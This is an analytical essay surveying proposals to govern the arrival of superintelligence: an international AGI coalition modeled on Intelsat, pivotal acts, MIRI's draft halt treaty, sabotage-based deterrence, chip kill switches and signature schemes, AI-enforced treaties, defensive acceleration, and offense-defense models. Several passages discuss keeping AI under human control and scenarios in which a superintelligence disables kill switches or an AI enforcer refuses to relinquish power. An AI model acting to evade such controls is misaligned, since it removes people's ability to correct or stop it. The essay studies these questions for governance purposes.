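| Rival systems | Forbidden to members | Allowed through a set procedure | Members need approval for very large training runs |
| How it ends | The US must convene talks on a replacement | No set date | New arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

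With 52% of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. For those decisions, the n in the earlier model is one, so an authoritarian American president would need no foreign accomplice. Major decisions, such as whom the AI should obey and when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree.

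The United States could also block any major decision, since everyone else together would have only 48% of the vote. The draft treaty counts enforcing the project's own agreements as a major decision, so if the United States broke them, its partners could not vote to enforce them without American support.

MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founders, so that two thirds would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards would be stronger than a voting rule, which a member could simply ignore. But the project has to decrypt a model before running it, so dividing the weights protects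 a stored copy better than one in use. A government with a working superintelligence might also find a way to disable the switches.

### Is a satellite network a fair model?

MacAskill and Hadshar say that AGI would be much more important militarily than communications satellites, and that this makes an agreement harder to reach. It could also make an agreement less likely to last. Intelsat could not use its satellites to coerce its members, and the armed forces had their own systems. But an AGI project with a decisive strategic advantage could defeat the states that were supposed to hold it to its deadline. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments in that situation.

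The balance of power might also shift in the opposite direction. In 1964 everyone expected the leader's advantage to decline, so its partners valued a promise to renegotiate, and the leader gave up relatively little by making one. During an intelligence explosion, the leader's advantage might grow until it no longer needed a deal. MacAskill and Hadshar recognize that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The Intelsat talks also took four years from the first conference to the final agreements coming into force, and an intelligence explosion might take much less time.

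In one respect, America's allies are stronger now than in 1964. The United States didn't need foreign technology to build satellites, but for AI it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Allies could use this dependence to demand a real share of control before AGI exists, but the threat to withhold chips weakens once the United States has enough of them. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading power will share a strategic technology and accept a smaller role later, but much weaker evidence that it would do so at the height of its power.

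MacAskill has also proposed a global convention to settle some questions before any country became that powerful. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks to decide when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI work for one month at that point and host talks. Any other country that verifiably paused could send delegates, who would draft treaties on subjects including AI development, new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital beings.

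The convention would need no new ruling body, and it would meet while threats to withhold chips or steal models were still effective. MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore the results. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, and that the talks could create a joint project to enforce the treaties. The plan would help most if the intelligence explosion took months or a few years. If it took days, it might be over before the delegates met. The experts could also declare an explosion that never came, which would make governments less likely to pause again.

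### How a lead buys time

Both the coalition and the convention depend on the leader being able to slow down without being overtaken. If two rivals are level, each has reason to fear that the other will keep going. A leader L months ahead can stop for L months, or work at half speed for 2L months, before its rival draws level. MacAskill thinks even a few months' pause at the right moment could be extremely valuable. The leader could use it to test its systems, keep people involved in decisions, and let governments react.

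Estimates from late 2026 suggest that the United States already has such a lead over China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that the United States is six to nine months ahead and has roughly seven times as much computing capacity. With that lead, American developers could work at half speed for 12 to 18 months before China caught up. MacAskill's one-month pause would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead.

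Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from its rooftop cooling equipment and its chips from Huawei's sales, and concluded that it had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Their 90% range for the Chinese site is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, but other estimates also indicate a large gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch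 up with Nvidia by 2030 because export controls limit its production.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that its lead in months matters less. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A rival with far fewer chips might therefore go through an intelligence explosion more slowly, which would lengthen America's lead.

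Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. MacAskill estimates that pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest American training runs. If so, the nine-to-one American advantage would shrink to about three-to-one for the biggest American developer against a fully pooled China. A rival can also erase a lead overnight by stealing the model.

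### Whether racing for a lead defeats its purpose

Some supporters of a coalition want it to get further ahead first. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. MacAskill's project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly make that trade to give developers more control over when to stop and start.

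Whether a coalition gains by speeding up its AGI program depends on how its rival reacts. Suppose the faster program brings AGI forward by 12 months. If China does not respond, the coalition loses 12 months of preparation now and gains 12 months in which it could pause later. This is a good trade if time is more useful close to AGI, when people can study the dangerous systems themselves. If China speeds up by six months in response, the coalition gains only six months, so each later month has to be worth at least twice as much as an earlier one. If there is also only an even chance that the coalition will use the extra time to slow down, each later month has to be worth at least four times as much.

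It is reasonable to doubt that the leader would pause. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a program created to beat China might be politically harder to slow down, even with a larger lead. Announcing the program could also provoke China to steal models or blockade Taiwan. Amadori and colleagues describe a related plan, in which democracies first make sure they will win and then offer their rivals a deal to stop the spread of dangerous AI. But the rivals would have the most reason for sabotage just before their defeat became certain.

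The estimates of China's computing power weaken the case for racing. If the United States already has seven to nine times as much as China, it can probably protect its lead by preventing theft and maintaining export controls, without training larger models sooner. China may resent export controls too, but they don't bring AGI closer.

### One Western project or several

A coalition could supervise several competing AI projects or combine them into one. In a 2024 study, Forethought concluded that merging all Western AGI work into a single project would probably be harmful, but stressed how uncertain this was. A merger would end racing between Western companies, but regulation might reduce it anyway, and competition can push companies to make safer products. A single project might protect its models better because it would have fewer systems to defend, but it would also be a more tempting target.

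The deciding consideration was the concentration of power. With several projects, rival experts can expose wrongdoing, and companies have to sell their best AI to keep up with one another. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and a small group inside it could more easily stage a coup. Its charter could require checks and balances, but the project would soon be strong enough to ignore them.

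MacAskill's 2026 proposal leans the other way, toward centralization, because a monopoly on AGI makes development easier to stop. He expects an international project to constrain any one country better than an American government project would, and to be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations. He hesitates to prefer it to regulated private companies because, as the earlier study also cautioned, centralizing the work could concentrate power and invite its abuse.

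One compromise is to limit the leader's advantage. The 2024 study suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would prevent any project from getting far ahead, but it would shorten the pause the leader could safely take. Another compromise would restrict a central project to basic training and safety testing, and require it to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This seems better because the central project could still decide when to train a more powerful model without controlling how everyone used the existing ones.

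### The pivotal act

In a more drastic version of the idea, the first group to build a safe AGI would act alone, using the AGI to stop every other AGI project, perhaps by destroying their chips. People who worry about AI risk call this a "pivotal act". Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate, expected that once one actor had AGI, others would have it within three months to two years, and that one of them would then destroy the world unless somebody prevented it.

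In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody had to stop unsafe projects, but he denied that the first developer should do this by force. He argued that a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI and could show them to governments and other influential outsiders, who could then regulate everyone. Critch also thought that merely planning such a forceful "pivotal act" would do harm. Rivals would fear an attack and race harder. The company would struggle to cooperate with others or keep its own staff's trust, and would feel pressure to act rashly once it had the means. He still supported developing ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, as long as AGI developers did not prepare to use them themselves.

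In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch then proposed reaching the same result through many smaller steps by many institutions. One example was an "AI immune system", which would combine much better computer security with a worldwide network of devices that could disable equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and that somebody would still have to monitor every computer and deal with countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all the world's advanced chips in order to be frank about how alarming any adequate plan would be.

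Yudkowsky is right that spreading enforcement over many institutions does not remove the need for it. But spreading it affects whether the enforcers could later be removed. If one laboratory has disabled all its rivals, nobody is left to make it step down, whereas many institutions might be able to restrain one another.

Another reply to Critch was that a careful, shared process may be safer in that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but more likely to let someone else cause one. When American regulators blocked early COVID-19 tests, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. How much this matters depends on the gap between the first AGI and the second. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from an act of Congress to a signed interim agreement, and they were allies who had little to fear from one another. Two years is the upper end of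 Yudkowsky's range for that gap, so a coalition that started negotiating only once AGI existed would probably be too late.

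## The case for rivals that restrain one another

A global enforcer and a leading coalition would both, at least for a while, have more power than anyone who might want to remove them. An older idea is that several powers can each be strong enough to stop the others from doing certain things, while none is strong enough to rule. If this works for dangerous technology, enforcement does not need concentrated power, and the fourth premise of the dilemma is false. Two detailed proposals from 2025 apply the idea to superintelligence: a treaty led by the United States and China, and a standoff in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects.

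### Negarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney develops the idea in *Bounding Power* (2007), a history of republican thinking about security. People may be in danger under anarchy, because nobody restrains their neighbors, or under hierarchy, because nobody restrains their ruler. Strengthening the ruler protects them from their neighbors but leaves them more exposed to the ruler. Deudney calls an order that guards against both dangers a "negarchy." Its members accept common institutions that can stop them from attacking one another, but keep enough power of their own to stop those institutions from dominating them.

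His main example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The Constitution barred the states from making treaties, and from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without the consent of Congress, so they could not easily arm against one another. But they kept their militias and appointed the officers, and the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. The federal government could call out the militias against a rebellion, but it had few other forces to send if most states refused.

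The union collapsed into a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. It had relied on a balance that new settlement could upset. Until 1850 there were as many slave states as free ones, so each side could block the other in the Senate. California's admission as a free state broke the tie, and after Abraham Lincoln won the election of 1860, many Southern leaders expected to lose permanently on slavery. The Constitution did not say whether a state could leave, and no institution had enough authority to settle the question peacefully. The North brought the departing states back by force, with an army that grew to about a million men, and the federal government came out of the war much stronger. Mutual restraint had lasted 74 years, a long time for an arms treaty but very short compared with a long reflection of thousands of years.

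The example also shows that mutual restraint protects whatever the members agree to leave alone. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, and the limits on federal power helped keep them enslaved. An order like this can preserve its members' options even when many of the people living under it have none.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict which training run would produce such a system, so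 the draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
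| Further training of models that predate the treaty, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used about three times as many operations as the ban allows. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10^25 operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train better general ones. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because otherwise people could train dangerous models on ever smaller computers.

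Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24, so a small owner could not easily cross that limit in secret. A hundred such clusters working together could reach it in a week, which is one reason the draft restricts research on training across scattered machines.

Large data centers could cross the limit much faster. At the same speed per chip, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, would need only three and a half hours. A run a thousand times larger would take almost five months there. A government could therefore break the treaty within hours of expelling its inspectors, but other countries would have longer to respond if a dangerous model needed far more computing than the limit allows.

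#### Who inspects and who punishes

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, monitor training and update the limits, and either council member could veto its decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site for every training run in the monitored range and approve it in writing. Any country in the treaty could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and if the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The United States and China would continue to gather intelligence on each other, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

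A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, however, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. When the council rules on a suspected violation, it can demand that the violator give up its chips or call for sanctions, but a violator that sits on the council can veto the ruling. These procedures constrain the smaller members much more than the United States and China, the two members most likely to build superintelligence.

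The main restraint on the United States and China is a separate article that lets any member act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The member should start with measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail or there is no time for them, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centers. It must explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not occupy territory permanently, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action, although a council member could again veto a finding against itself.

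Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes show that governments will bomb a facility to stop a technology they fear. They are weaker evidence about the most important case, the United States and China, because both countries have nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

#### One enforcer or two rivals

For every country except the United States and China, the treaty would look a lot like a global enforcer led by those two. The council can amend the treaty without the other members' votes, and members may attack the data centers of countries that never signed. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked afterward.

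Scher and colleagues explain why the treaty needs to reach so far. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, the next closest competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Two rivals can restrain each other without a higher authority, but their restraint will last only if they control everyone else. This is a substantial concession to the premise that enforcement needs concentrated power.

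Still, the council falls short of a singleton because its authority covers only AI and it cannot act against one of its own members. The two countries can jointly dictate what others do with advanced chips as long as they agree, but if they disagree, the council is deadlocked and they are left with the threat of sabotage or war. The draft allows more countries to join, which would spread control more widely but also add vetoes.

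#### How the halt would end

The treaty has no expiry date, although members would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. They leave the exact conditions for lifting it open but suggest several, including a research field that has spent years successfully solving AI control problems, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse.

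Loosening the limits requires both council members' consent, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. A permanent ban would rule out whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. But either country could also ignore the treaty and accept the risk of attack, so the halt might well end too soon.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could also help authoritarian governments, because it centralizes chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the present race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures and rate the risk of harmful lock-in under a halt as medium, lower than under an American national project. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who favor a halt, and even they do not rate its lock-in risk as low.

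### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to restrain one another even without a treaty. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals could not trust a promise not to do so, and they would also suffer if the country lost control of the system, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

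Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, so it requires weapons that would survive the attack and knowledge of who launched it. Sabotage would stop an AI project before anyone could use it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that sabotage therefore needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who was responsible.

The threatened response follows an escalation ladder. A worried government first spies on its rival's AI project, then sabotages it covertly, perhaps by interfering with a training run. If the project continues, the government moves on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. The final step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down and makes the next threat more believable.

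For this to work, rivals must be able to see one another's projects and damage them. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to move easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. To keep the standoff stable, governments should explain in advance what would trigger each response, build data centers far from cities, and avoid fortifying them. Inspections and jointly controlled off-switches could later replace some of the spying and sabotage.

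Barnett and Scher point out that a stable standoff requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the work. A company that protects its models well against theft may therefore make the standoff less stable.

#### Where to draw the red line

The main red line that Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that crossing this line would be hard to detect and that the line comes dangerously late. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could advance in small steps without ever clearly crossing it. A model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too, so it is hard to allow one and forbid the other. The proposal is also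 circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If those projections are wrong, inspections could support a limit set at an earlier stage. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold.

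The comparison is not very reassuring, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while a laboratory can automate another tenth of its research without any visible event. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. That line would be easier to monitor, but a government that enforced it would give up more of AI's benefits.

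#### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI expects sabotage of AI to have similarly partial effects. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier copy after an attack. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

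Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that abandons its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose that success is worth V, that sabotage works with probability q, and that a sabotaged country suffers an extra penalty C. Leaving aside the cost of the program, trying is worth

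(1 - q) × V - q × C.

If failure carries no penalty, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works half the time, the penalty has to be as large as the prize to deter an attempt. If it works 90% of the time, a penalty one ninth as large as the prize is enough. When the prize is world domination, deterrence requires either extremely reliable sabotage or a punishment so severe that it could start a war.

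Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend resources on protection, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. This is a good case for using sabotage to delay superintelligence, but delay only helps if governments use the time to arrange something more reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope the standoff will last for some years, until countries can move to a system they can verify.

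#### The pressure to strike early

Governments may attack too soon if they cannot see a rival's progress clearly and if AI can improve suddenly. Rehman's group and another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, raise this danger. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that it exists but blame the race to superintelligence, which would create the same pressure even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. They think clear warnings and a series of limited responses would make a sudden war less likely.

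They are right that critics should compare the policy with an unmanaged race, but a negotiated halt is also an alternative. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under mutual sabotage and low under a halt. Their comparison favors the halt partly because they assume governments have agreed to one, which neither the United States nor China was ready to do in 2025.

Two critics, Wildeford (in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*) and Oscar Delaney, question whether a country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If the critics are right, a government has less reason to risk war over a rival's project, so the threat of sabotage is less credible.

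In this system, coercive power belongs to countries that can attack another's data centers with hackers or missiles, mainly the United States, China and perhaps Russia. None of them is supreme, so there is no singleton, but other countries have little say. The unilateralist's curse also returns in a new form, because the most alarmed government decides when to attack. If three governments each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless project to be intolerable, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would attack it is about 14%. A mistaken attack may close few options if it only destroys a data center, which engineers can rebuild, but it could close a great many if it led to nuclear war.

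### An off-switch for every member

A more elaborate version of mutual sabotage would give every state in an international organization some ability to halt the others. The organization would gather most advanced chips in a few monitored sites, develop AI there, and cut off members that broke the rules. Members would hold remote off-switches, and perhaps 30% of them acting together could shut a site down. As a last resort, a state with suitable weapons could bomb a site. The organization would start with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries placed their coal and steel industries under common control in the 1950s.

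The 30% rule avoids a weakness in each of the other two designs. Under MIRI's draft, one council member can block action, while under mutual sabotage one alarmed government can attack. With the twenty actors of the earlier example, the chance that at least one wrongly judges a safe project to be dangerous is 64%, but the chance that at least six do is only about 1 in 3,000. Shared errors would raise that figure. The rule also makes a dangerous project hard to protect, because fifteen of the twenty would have to decline to act. The last resort partly undoes the rule's protection against false alarms, since any state with enough missiles could still attack alone.

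The organization itself is a bigger worry, because it could become an enforcer strong enough to disable the switches meant to control it. It would hold most of the world's advanced computing power and probably the best AI. The coal and steel community is a weak precedent because its executive could not have used coal and steel to overpower the members' armies.

MIRI's draft treaty includes simpler arrangements among its optional additions. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Or chipmakers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. These measures would leave power with the rivals and need no central organization with the best AI, which makes them the closest modern equivalent to Deudney's negarchy. But a country whose economy depended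 on AI would be giving its main rival a powerful weapon. A switch that only paused the chips would be safer, since either side could correct a mistake.

### Treaties enforced by AI

MacAskill has suggested that rivals could enforce a treaty with AI systems that both sides have inspected. Each side's experts would check that the systems apply the agreed terms and contain no instructions hidden by the other side. Neither government would then have to trust the other's future leaders to keep their word.

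Whether this removes the enforcer depends on what the AI controls. If it only watches for violations and reports them, it replaces the inspectors, and governments still have to punish violators. It could instead run inside each country's armed forces and data centers and refuse orders that would break the treaty. No outside body would then coerce anyone, although each government would lose some control over its own forces. If the AI commanded forces that could defeat any member, it would itself be the enforcer, and a singleton.

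All three versions depend on an inspection that nobody can yet perform. As Scher and colleagues say of present AI, no one can be certain why a system made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. An AI that could enforce a treaty against a superpower might also be the kind of system the treaty was meant to prevent. AI enforcement is therefore more promising for later agreements, such as dividing the resources of space, than for controlling the first superintelligence.

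An AI enforcer's reliability could also be a drawback. Governments often abandon treaties that no longer suit them, but the AI could hold them to the original terms for as long as it kept running, even if all of them later wanted something else. The parties could add a sunset clause that ended its authority on a set date unless they renewed it. Their inspectors would also have to establish that the AI would give up its power on that date.

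## The case for defensive technology and dispersed power

Rivals can restrain one another only if each keeps the means to sabotage, bomb or switch off the others' projects. Defensive technology is meant to make such threats unnecessary. If people can protect themselves easily, one actor's dangerous step does not decide everyone's future, and nobody needs the power to prevent it. Supporters of this approach reject the dilemma's second premise, that several actors can each close off the future alone, or at least deny that it will remain true. They think options survive best when attacks do little harm and no actor can impose an outcome on the rest.

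### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023 and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He wants people to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks better defense and dispersed power support each other. When attack is easy, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest, whereas easy defense lets free communities survive, as they did in Switzerland and in Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. He does not want defenses like castles, which were easy to defend but helped a few lords rule everyone else.

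| Area | Threat | Examples Buterin favors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Local production of necessities, satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Clean indoor air, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking | Secure chips, programs that run in isolation, mathematical proofs that software is correct |
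| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Prediction markets, scam warnings, fact-checks that users across the political spectrum approve |

Buterin thinks slowing technology down cannot work forever without totalitarian control, because whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will get ahead. He also rejects Bostrom's "freedom tags," a centralized safety measure, because the central authority may itself be the source of danger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

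In December 2025 he added that defense alone may not keep power dispersed. Large companies and governments benefit from economies of scale, and automation removes some of the inefficiency that used to hold them back. So he also favors rules that spread technology more widely, such as requiring rival products to work together.

Other supporters of dispersed power make a similar argument about AI. In a singleton world, everyone's safety depends on whether the builders of one extremely powerful system got its design right. In a plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and people can check one another. Concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, so they think anyone who wants a singleton should have to prove the need for one. This is a strong argument against tyranny. But no private individual in the twentieth century could have killed billions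 of people, so the record is weak evidence about how a plural world would cope if someone could.

### An emergency brake on AI chips

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who worry about AI safety. They said half a century might be long enough to build all these defenses, but AGI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous work.

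Buterin would start by making users of AI, and to some extent the companies that develop and offer it, legally liable for the harm it causes. He also suggests making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to do something catastrophic, which would give them a reason to secure their computers and laboratories. But lawsuits would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

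If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let the chip run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's. Consumer devices would be exempt. At a critical moment, the scheme could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years.

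This proposal lends considerable support to the case for an enforcer, because someone has to make every chipmaker include the component, look for chips without it, and deal with governments that make their own. Buterin suggests random inspections, but a government that refused them would raise the same problems as one that refused to join MIRI's treaty.

The power would be narrow, however, because the three bodies could stop AI but their signatures would not give them any AI of their own. The chips would run only if all three signed, so any one body could stop them. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous situation to be safe, and their errors are independent. All three would then sign by mistake only once in 8,000 such cases. If each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a harmless situation, at least one will refuse about 14% of the time. A false alarm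 could be very expensive, but the bodies could correct it by signing again. A more serious weakness is that any body could threaten not to sign to extract concessions.

Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps. He expects laptops to match what supercomputers could do about five years earlier, and his scheme would not restrict laptops. The pause would therefore be useful only if people had much better defenses by the time laptops caught up.

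### What defensive advantage has to mean

Defensive advantage means that protecting oneself takes far fewer resources than attacking. To keep a civilization's options open, this has to be true of the worst attacks, not just typical ones. One engineered pathogen could still destroy a civilization that had nearly eliminated burglary and hacking. The poorest people must also be able to afford protection, unless others can stay safe when the poorest fail to protect themselves.

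The defense also has to arrive in time. Buterin notes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, if people work at it. Cities cleaned up their smog, and an international agreement let the ozone layer recover. But those dangers built up over decades, and enough people survived to respond to them.

A civilization can lose options without anyone being attacked. The first company to claim another planet's resources might meet no resistance, and cheap defenses would then help it keep them. Excellent defenses would also make a dictator harder for outsiders to remove. Whether defensive technology disperses power therefore depends on who can use it. A missile shield protects whoever controls it, unlike a mask, which protects its wearer against anyone.

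Partial progress in defense may even make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need many weapons to deter each other and their wars are large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. A world where attack is very easy could therefore get worse before it gets better as its defenses improve. This result probably doesn't apply to engineered pandemics, because they could be very destructive even when attack is easy.

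### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Technology often helps both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increases in investment favor the attacker at first, then the defender once investment is high enough.

Their cyberattack model concerns "zero days," flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random. If neither number exceeds N, the attacker can expect to have

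A × (N - D) / N

zero days. The fraction (N - D) / N is the share of the flaws that the defender missed. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | about 10 |
| 999 | about 1 |

When an attacker and a defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more openings. Once each has found half the flaws, further searching favors the defender, because fewer flaws remain for the defender to miss. More resources on both sides can also come to favor the defender in war. France fortified its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 German forces went around it. If both sides had had twice the resources,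 France might have closed the gap.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions under which defense wins in the end. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, the defender must eventually be able to protect every point, and an attack that fails everywhere must do no harm. Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition, because a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. The larger attack leaves the ship worse off even though its defenses have grown as fast as the threat.

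### Recent evidence from software

AI has begun to test the cyberattack model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had given about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on a large scale. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search open-source software and found an estimated 23,019 flaws, of which 6,202 were serious, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026).

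Once flaws are found, they still have to be fixed. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the open-source flaws to the people who maintain the software, and it knew of fixes for 97, or about 6%. The figure is low partly because the reports were recent. As Anthropic explains, developers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the tiny number of fixes odd and criticized the company for withholding details that would let others check its data.

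*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) drops Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplifying assumption that nobody introduces new flaws. In its model, flaws keep appearing and repair teams can handle only so many at once. If AI finds 100 flaws a week and a team can fix 60, more than 2,000 remain unfixed after a year. Faster discovery then does little for the defender, who would gain more from faster repairs, less exposed software and fewer connections between systems.

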